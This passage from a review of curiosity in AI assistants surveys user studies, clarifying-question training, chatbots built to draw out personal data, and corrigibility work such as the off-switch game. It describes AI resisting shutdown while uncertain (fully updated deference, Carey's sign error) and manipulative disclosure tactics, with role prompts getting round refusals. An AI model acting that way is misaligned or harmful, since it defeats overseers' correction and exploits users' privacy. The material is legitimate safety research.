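The length term counts the text that the user has to read and write, $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, and another language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but leaves out several details. The untrained model guesses them and gets the program wrong, while CollabLLM asks about them. A reward for immediate task success gives both responses zero, but the question scores much higher after two simulated turns.

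The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with this reward. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model and with the untrained model instructed to ask questions. The first three rows use simulated users. The last two are from a test on short passages of text, for which the model had no special training.

| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
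| Similarity of document to the target article | 32.2% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Ambiguous questions that it asked about | 16.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Clear questions that it answered directly | 90.4% | – | 72.3% |

The last two rows show a trade-off. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are ambiguous. The untrained model would ask about 2 of those and ask about 9 needless questions on the other 90. CollabLLM would ask about 5 of the 10 but also ask about 25 needless questions. The length penalty evidently did not teach CollabLLM to ask only when necessary, at least outside the tasks it was trained on.

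CollabLLM is the only one of the three training methods that was also tested with real people. Wu and colleagues asked 201 paid participants to each write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and participants took 10.4% less time. They took 15.6% less time than those using the model that was only told to ask questions. One participant complained that that model "asked me the same questions over and over", and CollabLLM drew a similar complaint about repeating information. Each participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study doesn't show how many would have preferred to get a draft immediately and leave.

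The interactivity term also calls for some caution because it rewards conversations that an AI judge rates as engaging, whether or not the user needed them. It is closer to the per-turn accuracy reward than to a reward for good results. Wu and colleagues also report a 46.3% gain in interactivity, but this is weaker evidence than the participants' ratings because training rewarded interactivity directly.

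The headline figures for the three methods cannot be used to rank them because they come from different tasks, judges and baselines. The exercise task does allow one direct comparison, in which rewarding only the final recommendation gave 68.5% and adding a curiosity reward gave up to 87.5%. With only a reward for the result, the assistant has to work out which questions mattered, but a curiosity reward gives it that information immediately. CollabLLM gets a similar benefit by simulating how the conversation continues, though it has to generate extra conversations for every response it scores.

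All three methods depend on a target that exists before the conversation starts: the true type, the ideal answer, or a finished article that the simulated user is trying to reproduce. The assistant cannot change that target by influencing the user. A company that trains an assistant on customer conversations usually has no such target, and the obvious substitute is the user's rating at the end of the conversation. This is the final objective in Carroll and colleagues' table. Under it, an assistant can earn a high rating by giving people what they wanted or by changing what they want.

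## How people respond to assistants that ask questions

Most of the results in the last two sections come from simulated users, which don't get tired of questions or have private lives to protect, so those results may not carry over to people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which 283 people compared writing assistants trained with two different simulators. People preferred the first assistant to the original version in 58.1% of comparisons. They preferred the second to the original in 50.6%, which is statistically no better than chance.

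### Two questions before an answer

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested clarifying questions on 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. The assistant answered half of the participants immediately. It first asked the other half two questions about their preferences, then followed their replies in its answer.

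The researchers had prepared the answers in advance and planted a mistake in two of every three. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. If they told the assistant they wanted to install it themselves, the faulty answer recommended a self-installation lock that took two weeks to arrive. This matched the preference they had just expressed but missed the one-week deadline shown on their screen.

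| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the gain in satisfaction is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. They also asked for fewer changes based on taste afterwards, in 11% of cases compared with 19%.

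The drawback is that people checked less. Questions made them more likely to accept both good and bad answers, by about the same amount, so the gap between the two hardly changed (22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them). Whether asking is worthwhile depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are faulty. At the rates in the table, asking leads people to accept about 13.5 more of the 90 good answers without revision, and about 1.3 more of the 10 faulty ones. Asking is worthwhile unless an unnoticed mistake does more than ten times as much harm as an extra round of revision. A mistake about earbuds probably doesn't, but one about a medicine or a lease might. The rates may also differ outside the experiment, where fewer answers are wrong and people have to live with their decisions.

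People were less careful about the topics that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake concerned one of those topics and 43% when it concerned something else. They described the mistake in a written request in 23% of cases when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about and 37% when it didn't. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or they may look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their wishes. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant that asked no questions had to pick preferences at random and so also gave answers that fitted less well. Either way, an assistant can identify the topics it has asked about, and the researchers suggest that it should check those parts of its answer more thoroughly.

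The questions were also unusually good. The researchers generated 54 candidates with GPT-5, kept the best 18, and listed the advantages and disadvantages of two possible replies to each. Earlier work they cite found that good clarifying questions help people search for information and poor ones hinder them. Participants in the CollabLLM study in the previous section complained about repeated questions, so the favourable ratings here don't extend to every assistant that asks questions.

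In conversation, people keep checking that they understand each other by asking, confirming and acknowledging. Shaikh and colleagues, whom Zheng and colleagues cite, found that language models do this far less than people and usually carry on as if both sides already understood each other. Commercial assistants are starting to ask clarifying questions before they answer. Zheng and colleagues give OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's agent development kit as examples, citing the companies' documentation.

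### Robots that look curious

Earlier evidence about how people react to curious machines comes from robots. In *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020) started from a reward much like those in the section on reinforcement learning. A robot in a room with eight boxes gets an extrinsic reward for telling its user what is in the box they asked about and an intrinsic reward for looking into any box it hasn't checked, and it loses a little reward with each step. If the intrinsic reward is low, the robot goes straight to the requested box and back, but if it is higher than the extrinsic reward, the robot inspects every box before it reports.

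The researchers filmed a robot making short detours of this kind and showed the videos to 264 people in three online surveys. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, from the 120 viewers in the third survey.

| What the robot did | Competence | Curiosity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked only the requested box | 4.36 | 2.80 |
| Also checked another box and didn't mention it | 3.42 | 3.98 |
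| Also reported what was in the other box | 3.53 | 4.10 |
| Said it had checked because it was curious | 3.58 | 4.42 |
| Said it had checked because the contents might be useful to know | 3.76 | 4.23 |

Viewers recognised the detour as curiosity and rated the robot as less competent for it. They also found the robot more intrusive and liked it less, whatever it said afterwards. When the robot explained the detour as useful, it recovered just over a third of the lost competence rating. In the second survey, the extra box turned out to be the one the user wanted next, which also recovered about a third of the loss. Calling the detour curiosity made the robot seem more human, but also more intrusive, than calling it useful. The viewers only watched a video of someone else's robot, so the ratings don't show how they would have felt after working with it for a week.

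People responded better to questions that were part of a shared activity. In *Expression of Curiosity in Social Robots*, Ceha, Chhibber and colleagues (2019) had 30 students play a rock-classification game with a small humanoid robot, and analysed data from 29 of them. The robot gave the same facts in every version. The neutral version stated them ("I believe holes can form when gas bubbles cool"). Two curious versions turned them into questions, and one of these also explained why the robot was curious. Students rated the neutral robot's curiosity at 3.8 out of 7 and that of both curious robots at 5.9.

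The curious robots also led students to ask more questions themselves. Students with the neutral robot asked an average of 1 question about the task, while those with the curious robot asked 8.9 and those with the curious robot that gave its reasons asked 3.2. These averages are rough, since each group had only nine or ten students and individuals varied widely. The students didn't learn more from the curious robots or like them more. One student complained that hearing the same question after every round made the robot seem more robotic.

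In a more recent study, *Investigating LLM-Driven Curiosity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Belardinelli and colleagues (2025) had 20 people make pizzas or cocktails with a two-armed robot controlled by GPT-4o. The robot had the same abilities throughout, but its instructions gave it either a curious or a non-curious character. The curious version might shake a container to check whether anything was inside, or ask what other toppings the person usually liked. People preferred it and saw it as more human-like and autonomous, although preparing the food took longer.

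The three studies used different robots and measures, and two of them were small, so they can't show why people reacted differently. One plausible reason is that the questions in the game and the kitchen were about what the person was doing at that moment, while the detour to another box delayed a task for no reason the user could see.

### Chatbots designed to draw people out

People can enjoy a conversation and still reveal more than is good for them. The most direct test of this is *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, made by combining three open models with four sets of instructions. Participants learned that the study was about privacy only after it ended, when they could withdraw their data.

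| Style | What the chatbot was to do | Personal information obtained | How people judged it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Chat with the user | Least, and usually close to none | Low risk |
| Direct | Ask for personal details in every exchange | Most, level with user-benefit | Risky, with too many irrelevant questions |
| User-benefit | Help first, then ask | Most, level with direct | Much the same as direct |
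| Reciprocal | Help and ask, but also sympathise, tell relatable stories and promise confidentiality | Less than those two, but more than ordinary | About as trustworthy and relevant as ordinary |

The paper rates the reciprocal style the most effective when quantity of information and perceived risk are considered together. The blunter styles, direct and user-benefit, collected more information, but it was less reliable. The researchers compared what some participants had told the chatbot with the records of the platform that recruited them, and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 16 had talked to a direct chatbot, 17 to a user-benefit one, 4 to a reciprocal one and 3 to an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbot gave people few occasions to lie because it seldom asked for anything. The reciprocal chatbots asked about as often as the direct ones, so the difference between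 those two is better evidence that the friendlier style got more honest answers.

In the transcripts, people expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with direct chatbots, 19% of those with user-benefit chatbots, and none with reciprocal ones. One person wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another had asked for advice on changing jobs and expected questions about their skills, but the chatbot asked for their name and age. Several disliked getting three questions at once, which the largest model tended to do. That model also obtained the most information.

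People shared far more personal information with the chatbot than on a form. In a follow-up, 50 new participants saw an optional form that promised a more personal chat in return for their details. Only 24% gave any, compared with 93% of people who talked to the reciprocal version of the largest model. People also told the chatbot stories that no form would have covered, such as one person's account of a mother who opposed their marriage.

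King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that chatbots led people to reveal up to 12.5 times more information. All its figures count each piece of information equally, so a hobby counts as much as an illness. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. They may also have been more trusting than usual because the conversations took place in a single session of a university study. The models refused a plain instruction to collect personal details but complied when given a role such as detective, and anyone who can write a paragraph of text can give them such a role.

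### Why rewarding knowledge of the user sets no limit

Someone had to instruct those chatbots to collect personal information. A reward for learning about the user could produce similar behaviour without that instruction, because expected information gain measures only how much a belief changes. Suppose an assistant's user model includes the user's birth month. If all twelve months are equally likely, an honest reply yields $\log_2 12 = 3.58$ bits. The question about short and full answers from the first section yields 0.531 bits. An agent that scores questions by bits about the user therefore rates the birth month question almost seven times as highly, even though the reply makes no difference to the assistant's answer.

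A designer can narrow the target to the user's preferred answer length. This helps, but personal facts correlated with that preference still have some value. If 70% of older users and 30% of younger users want full answers, and the two groups are equally large, knowing a user's group yields 0.119 bits about the preference. The agent still has a reason to find out the user's age, even though it could ask about the preference directly.

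The reward also doesn't distinguish between what a person tells the agent and what the agent infers. Zhan and colleagues cite research by Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer traits such as location, income, age and sex from what people write, even when the information is incomplete or partly wrong. For example, a user who declines to give their age can still reveal it by mentioning the year they left school. Some of the information may be about relatives or friends who aren't part of the conversation and never gave consent.

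Storage is a related problem. An agent rewarded for predicting its user accurately has a reason to keep every fact that might help with a later prediction, and the reward includes no criterion for deleting any of them. The reward also doesn't favour considerate questioning for its own sake. Since false answers make a user model less accurate, such an agent might well learn the reciprocal style, with its sympathy and promises of confidentiality, only because people answer it more truthfully. No experiment has shown this, but the disclosure study's results suggest that the incentive exists.

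### Limits on asking, keeping and using

The most obvious remedy is to ask only for what the task needs, which includes the job-seeker's skills but not their name. Some relevant questions are still too private, though. Knowing a person's medical history might improve career advice, but they may not want to discuss it with a chatbot.

For private questions, a fixed rule is safer than a penalty. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per bit of information and loses 2 points for asking a private question. It would still ask for someone's birth month, because the answer earns 3.58 points, leaving a net score of 1.58. A designer could raise the penalty, but a sufficiently informative question would always outweigh it. Removing the question from the list of permitted actions stops the agent from asking it, however informative the answer would be, but the agent could still infer the answer.

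The second remedy is consent, and a reply alone doesn't establish it. When a form stated plainly that giving details was optional, 76% of people declined, while nearly everyone disclosed something once a chatbot had drawn them into conversation. The two situations differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure how many people revealed things against their will, but it does suggest that a reply given during a chat is weak evidence of a considered choice. An assistant can ask for that choice separately by explaining why it is asking, saying that the user can skip the question, and asking again before it saves the reply.

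Limiting what an assistant remembers reduces the harm when someone regrets sharing a detail. The assistant can discard personal information by default at the end of a conversation, keep only what the user has approved, and let the user see and delete what it keeps. The limits have to cover inferences too, because deleting a user's mention of an illness achieves little if the user model still records the illness. The drawback is that the assistant will have to ask some questions again.

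None of these remedies settles what an assistant may do with information it has properly obtained. Privacy researchers use the term contextual integrity for the view that information should be used according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Likewise, a user who mentions a bad back while asking for an exercise plan has not agreed to let the assistant mention it in a job application. On this view, labelling facts as private or public is the wrong approach, because whether a fact should be shared depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

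Zhan and colleagues recommend tools that consider context when they warn people about a disclosure or block it. But they note that a chatbot that offers sympathy and promises confidentiality makes the conversation seem like an appropriate place to share private information, so a tool that relies on the conversation alone could be misled as easily as the user. They also doubt that educating users will be enough, because people can't weigh every possible consequence of each reply. They would put more responsibility on developers and on the online stores that distribute chatbots, which could audit a chatbot's instructions and where it sends its data.

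### A curious manner and a curious objective

*Developing and Validating the Perceived System Curiosity Scale (PSC)* (Leusmann, Villa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes functional curiosity, which helps a system learn, from observable curiosity, which is how a system shows people that it wants to learn. The questionnaire measures observable curiosity, so a system can score high whether or not it learned anything. It has 12 statements about how exploratory, investigative and socially curious a system seems. The researchers selected the statements with the help of 414 participants and then validated the questionnaire with 320 others.

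The robot in the rock game is the clearest case of an assistant that seemed curious without having an information-seeking objective. It received no reward for gaining information, and a hidden operator chose its questions from a prepared list. The cooking robot's curious character came from a written description. The disclosure chatbots had instructions to gather information but received no reward for succeeding.

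A developer can also train a language model to seem curious by rewarding replies that sound interested. The model learns to produce sentences a curious person would say, but it may ask which toppings someone likes and then ignore the answer, because the reward depended on the question. An objective that rewards information depends instead on what the agent believes after receiving the answer. An agent with this objective has little reason to ask for information it already has, and it may not seem curious at all if it can learn more from the user's files than from conversation.

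Observers could try to tell whether an assistant is seeking information or only has a curious manner by giving it the answer before it asks. An assistant seeking information should drop the question or move on to something it doesn't know, while the other kind may ask anyway. The test isn't conclusive, since an assistant trained to converse well would also avoid asking about what it has just been told. Checking whether the reply changes the assistant's later predictions and decisions is more informative.

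The right correction for needless questions depends on why the assistant asks them. If it asks because raters liked such questions, its developer can change the examples or the instructions. But if it asks because information earns a reward, training it to ask less may only lead it to gather information through inferences and stored records that the user never sees.

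## Uncertainty about human goals as a reason to ask and defer

An assistant that earns a reward for every fact about its user has no reason to stop collecting them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have instead proposed a machine whose only goal is to give a person what they want, and which starts out unsure what that is. It has a reason to find out only while the answer could change what it does for the person. In the terms of the first section, its curiosity is instrumental and its curiosity coefficient is zero.

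### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote this idea down as a game for two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The person and the machine act in the same world and try to maximise the same total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the machine, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\theta$ represents what the person wants, which only the person knows. The machine begins with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Because $R$ is the person's reward, a machine that learns that someone wants coffee will try to get it for them, not for itself.

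The formula has no term for information, so asking, watching and accepting correction are valuable only when they lead to better help. If $R$ includes the time and privacy a person loses by answering a question, that loss also reduces the machine's reward. Asking for a user's birth month would earn 3.58 bits under the reward in the previous section, but it has no value here if the answer would not change the machine's reply.

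The person also has a reason to teach the machine what they value. In one example, the machine does not know how much a person values paperclips relative to staples, and at first it considers every proportion equally likely. The person makes two items while the machine watches, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the machine saw this, it would conclude that the person prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they give up 0.04, but the machine infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

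### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from correcting it by switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In their model, a machine is uncertain how valuable an action would be to a person. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

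Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows what they want and never makes a mistake will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, deferring is worth

$$0.6\times0.8\times1 + 0.4\times0.2\times(-2) = 0.32.$$

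The table compares this case with one in which the machine is 99% sure that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.788 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether an action would be good or bad, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

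With the person who sometimes errs, the machine defers when it is 60% sure the action is good, but acts without permission when it is 99% sure. Information never has negative value to an agent that can ignore it, but a machine that defers must obey the reply. At 99%, a no from this person would lower the machine's belief only to 96%, and acting would still look better than stopping. The reply is therefore worthless to the machine, and having to obey it would lower its expected payoff by 0.182. With these payoffs, the machine defers to this person only when it puts the probability that the action is good between 33% and 89%.

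Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes not defer. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also warn that making a machine less certain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. In the numerical example, a machine that should be 99% sure but is only 60% sure loses 0.182 by deferring to a person who sometimes errs. The opposite mistake causes a larger loss of 0.52, because a machine that is 99% sure when it should be 60% sure acts at once and gets −0.2 instead of the 0.32 it would get by deferring.

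*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the person can err, a machine will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper therefore advises against building such machines with learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

### How small the incentive can be

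The advantage of deferring can be so small that a minor complication reverses it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with all values equally likely, booking it is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

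Neth points out that the proof assumes Rob learns Alice's real preference, but a noisy line could turn her "yes" into "no". In the case with the higher range, asking stops being worthwhile once Rob mishears the answer more than about 1.2% of the time. Asking can also stop being worthwhile if it burdens the person. In the table above, a machine that is 99% sure gains only 0.02 by deferring to a perfect judge, so it would not ask if the burden were greater than that.

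Neth also questions whether machines will value learning. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that is unsure whether it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse free information, and exact updating is too hard to compute in general. These points count against a guarantee that machines will defer, but they do not show that a well-designed machine would usually refuse to defer.

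The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

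| The computer runs | Program written for 1.0 | Program written for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, the average rises to 1.75, so even a perfectly rational person can be better off when the assistant doesn't always ask. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Designers therefore can't assume that informing the user better will make the system easier to stop.

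### When the machine's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer's mistake gives the machine wrong beliefs about what people might want. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine treat the −50 as +54. A machine with this error always prefers the risky action, whatever the person tells it, because it believes the action is worth at least 2.

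In 5% of games, the error occurs and the action is terrible for the person. Those games contribute −2.5 to the average, and the rest can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty machine has no incentive to follow it. The machine is uncertain about the person throughout and learns from what they say, but its uncertainty does not cover the mistake in its program.

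If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This still fails if the faulty machine can avoid situations where the instruction works. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify, and a design that gives the machine no incentive to remove it.

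*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how a machine could detect that its model of a person is wrong, and suggests that machines should lean towards obedience. In one method, the machine follows orders for a trial period and keeps obeying afterwards if its model predicted those orders badly. Carey replies that this test can miss errors, because a machine that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will predict the person's orders perfectly and may then carry out the bad action.

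### Fully updated deference

A related objection applies even if the machine is still very uncertain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers a machine that gives equal probability to three possible goals. It starts to pursue one, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that one of the other two must be right. If fully achieving the right goal is worth 1, a compromise between the remaining two is worth 0.5, and what people would achieve on their own is worth 0.7, then shutting down looks better than the compromise.

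But the machine may also be able to avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If this option is worth 0.95, the machine will resist being switched off now because it expects to know enough later. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to want people's information but no lasting reason to leave them in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that if the machine can learn from anything besides the switch, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

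If the right goal is among the three, the person gets what they wanted, though without having agreed to it. If it is not, they can no longer stop the machine. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is curious about people and asks which colour they like, but uses the answer only to choose the colour of its paperclips.

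In the same article, Russell replied that the paperclip machine must have started by assigning zero probability to everything people really want, which a sensible designer would avoid. A machine with a broad initial belief would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell also argued that "keep observing" is an action the machine can propose, so unless it is sure how people would respond, it has a reason to let them veto the proposal. He added that if the learned goal is close enough to the true one to give people at least 99.9% of what was possible, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

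Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the approach, answered that a machine can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, once it expects that further evidence is not worth collecting. He also believes that any learning rule people can write down today would settle on a goal far from what they want. With a perfect rule, nobody would need to switch the machine off, but it still would not let them do so.

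The article suggests that the dispute depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. Carey's sign error shows this could happen through an ordinary bug, and Russell's 99.9% reply covers only mistakes with small consequences. But the objection matters most for a machine that can evade its off switch and learn nearly everything it needs without people's cooperation. Uncertainty still gives a weaker machine a reason to ask, but designers need a separate safeguard for errors the machine's uncertainty doesn't include.

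Some premature confidence may be correctable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. With two blocks left, shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. A standard robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone. If the person puts a block at the side, which they would always do for A and half the time for B, the robot's belief in A rises from $b$ to

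$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If the robot starts out 30% sure that the person wants A, it ends up 46% sure and completes B. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot also completes B. So if the person wants A but the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of B, neither move can stop it from completing B.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a robot that treats the person's move as a message. Someone who wanted B would have made that clear by putting the block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that they want A. If the person is rational enough, the robot becomes almost certain of A, whatever it believed at first. This corrects overconfidence about the shapes on the robot's list, as long as the person's moves can distinguish them, but it doesn't help if the shape they want isn't on the list. The tests were calculations for this simple task and involved no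 real people.

### Assistance in Minecraft

Assistance games had little practical use for years because solving them takes so much computation. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. An assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. Each correct block adds 1 point, and each incorrect block subtracts 1.

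PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

The training also required a simulated person. One trained only to maximise points completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. The researchers therefore made one that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions, and it completed 26%. The table shows the results when this simulated builder worked with different assistants.

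| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two blocks it had placed incorrectly, it removed others itself.

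These results are good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant learned by watching and never asked a question in words, it had no off switch to disable, and the goal was always a house. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a shortcut with PPO, rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They note a possible danger, which is that the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks instead.

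They suggest training language models in the same way. Chat messages would be the actions, the user's task would be hidden from the assistant, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user without completing the task would score badly. Like the training methods described earlier, this approach depends on a target fixed before the conversation begins.

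Real assistants also serve people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that a person may then get more of the machine's help by misrepresenting their wishes. They examine whether making people act on their stated preferences, at some personal sacrifice, would discourage this.

### Caution in active inference

Active inference offers another way to make a machine curious about people for their benefit. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, propose an agent that models other agents' minds, including what they expect and prefer. They define a person's wellbeing as the log probability of the person's experiences under that person's own model of the world, and harm as its negative. An agent whose only concern was the harm $h$ to one person would choose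 the plan $\pi$ with the lowest value of

$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(h\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(h)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(h\mid\pi)}\big[H(Y\mid h)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}},$$

where $\tilde p(h)$ gives high probability to little or no harm. The risk term makes the agent cautious. If its preferred distribution gives serious harm a probability of 1%, a plan with a 10% chance of serious harm has a risk of 0.14 nats and a plan with a 50% chance has a risk of 1.61. The ambiguity term favours plans that will show clearly how the person is doing, such as asking them.

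An active inference agent values information directly, unlike the machine in the assistance game, but this does little to keep it deferring to people. If the machine in the off-switch example is 99% sure and the person errs 20% of the time, the person's reply provides only 0.008 nats of information. The machine would have to give information a weight of more than 22 to make up for the 0.182 it expects to lose by deferring.

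The definition of wellbeing is also questionable. It scores an experience by the natural log of its probability under the person's model, so an experience with a 90% probability scores −0.11 and one with a 10% probability scores −2.30. Active inference uses the same model for what people expect and what they prefer, so the measure may not distinguish a life someone likes from one they have become used to. An agent could raise the score by making the person's life more predictable.

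Da Costa and colleagues present the proposal as a concept, since nobody has yet built agents that can learn such detailed models of other minds. They warn that understanding people does not make an agent kind to them, because a hostile agent could use the same knowledge to manipulate them. Even an agent that aimed to improve someone's wellbeing might decide that a white lie was the best way to do so.

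## Harm from agents that explore to learn

An agent learns most from actions whose results it can't predict, so it also can't foresee the harm those actions might do. Suppose a maintenance robot is learning which valves in a factory leak when it opens them. Before it has opened a valve, it treats every possible leak rate as equally likely. The table shows how likely the robot thinks a leak is the next time it opens a valve that has never leaked.

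| Safe openings so far | Predicted chance of a leak | Expected information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.279 bits |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.051 bits |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.006 bits |

A robot that chooses actions only for the information they provide will open an untried valve first, even though it estimates a 50% chance that the valve will leak.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early statement of the problem, points out that common methods of exploring either pick actions at random or assume that untried actions are good, so they do nothing to avoid danger. Methods that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could be worse, because a bad plan carried out consistently can do more damage than a few random moves.

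Even a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. Amodei and colleagues note that someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. The robot in the table has no such knowledge, because it starts with the same belief about every valve. Developers often supply the missing knowledge as a fixed rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

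Researchers had already written a lot about safe exploration by 2016. The later work most relevant to curiosity is a 2020 theorem about agents that never stop exploring, and a few language-model tests from 2024 and 2026.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

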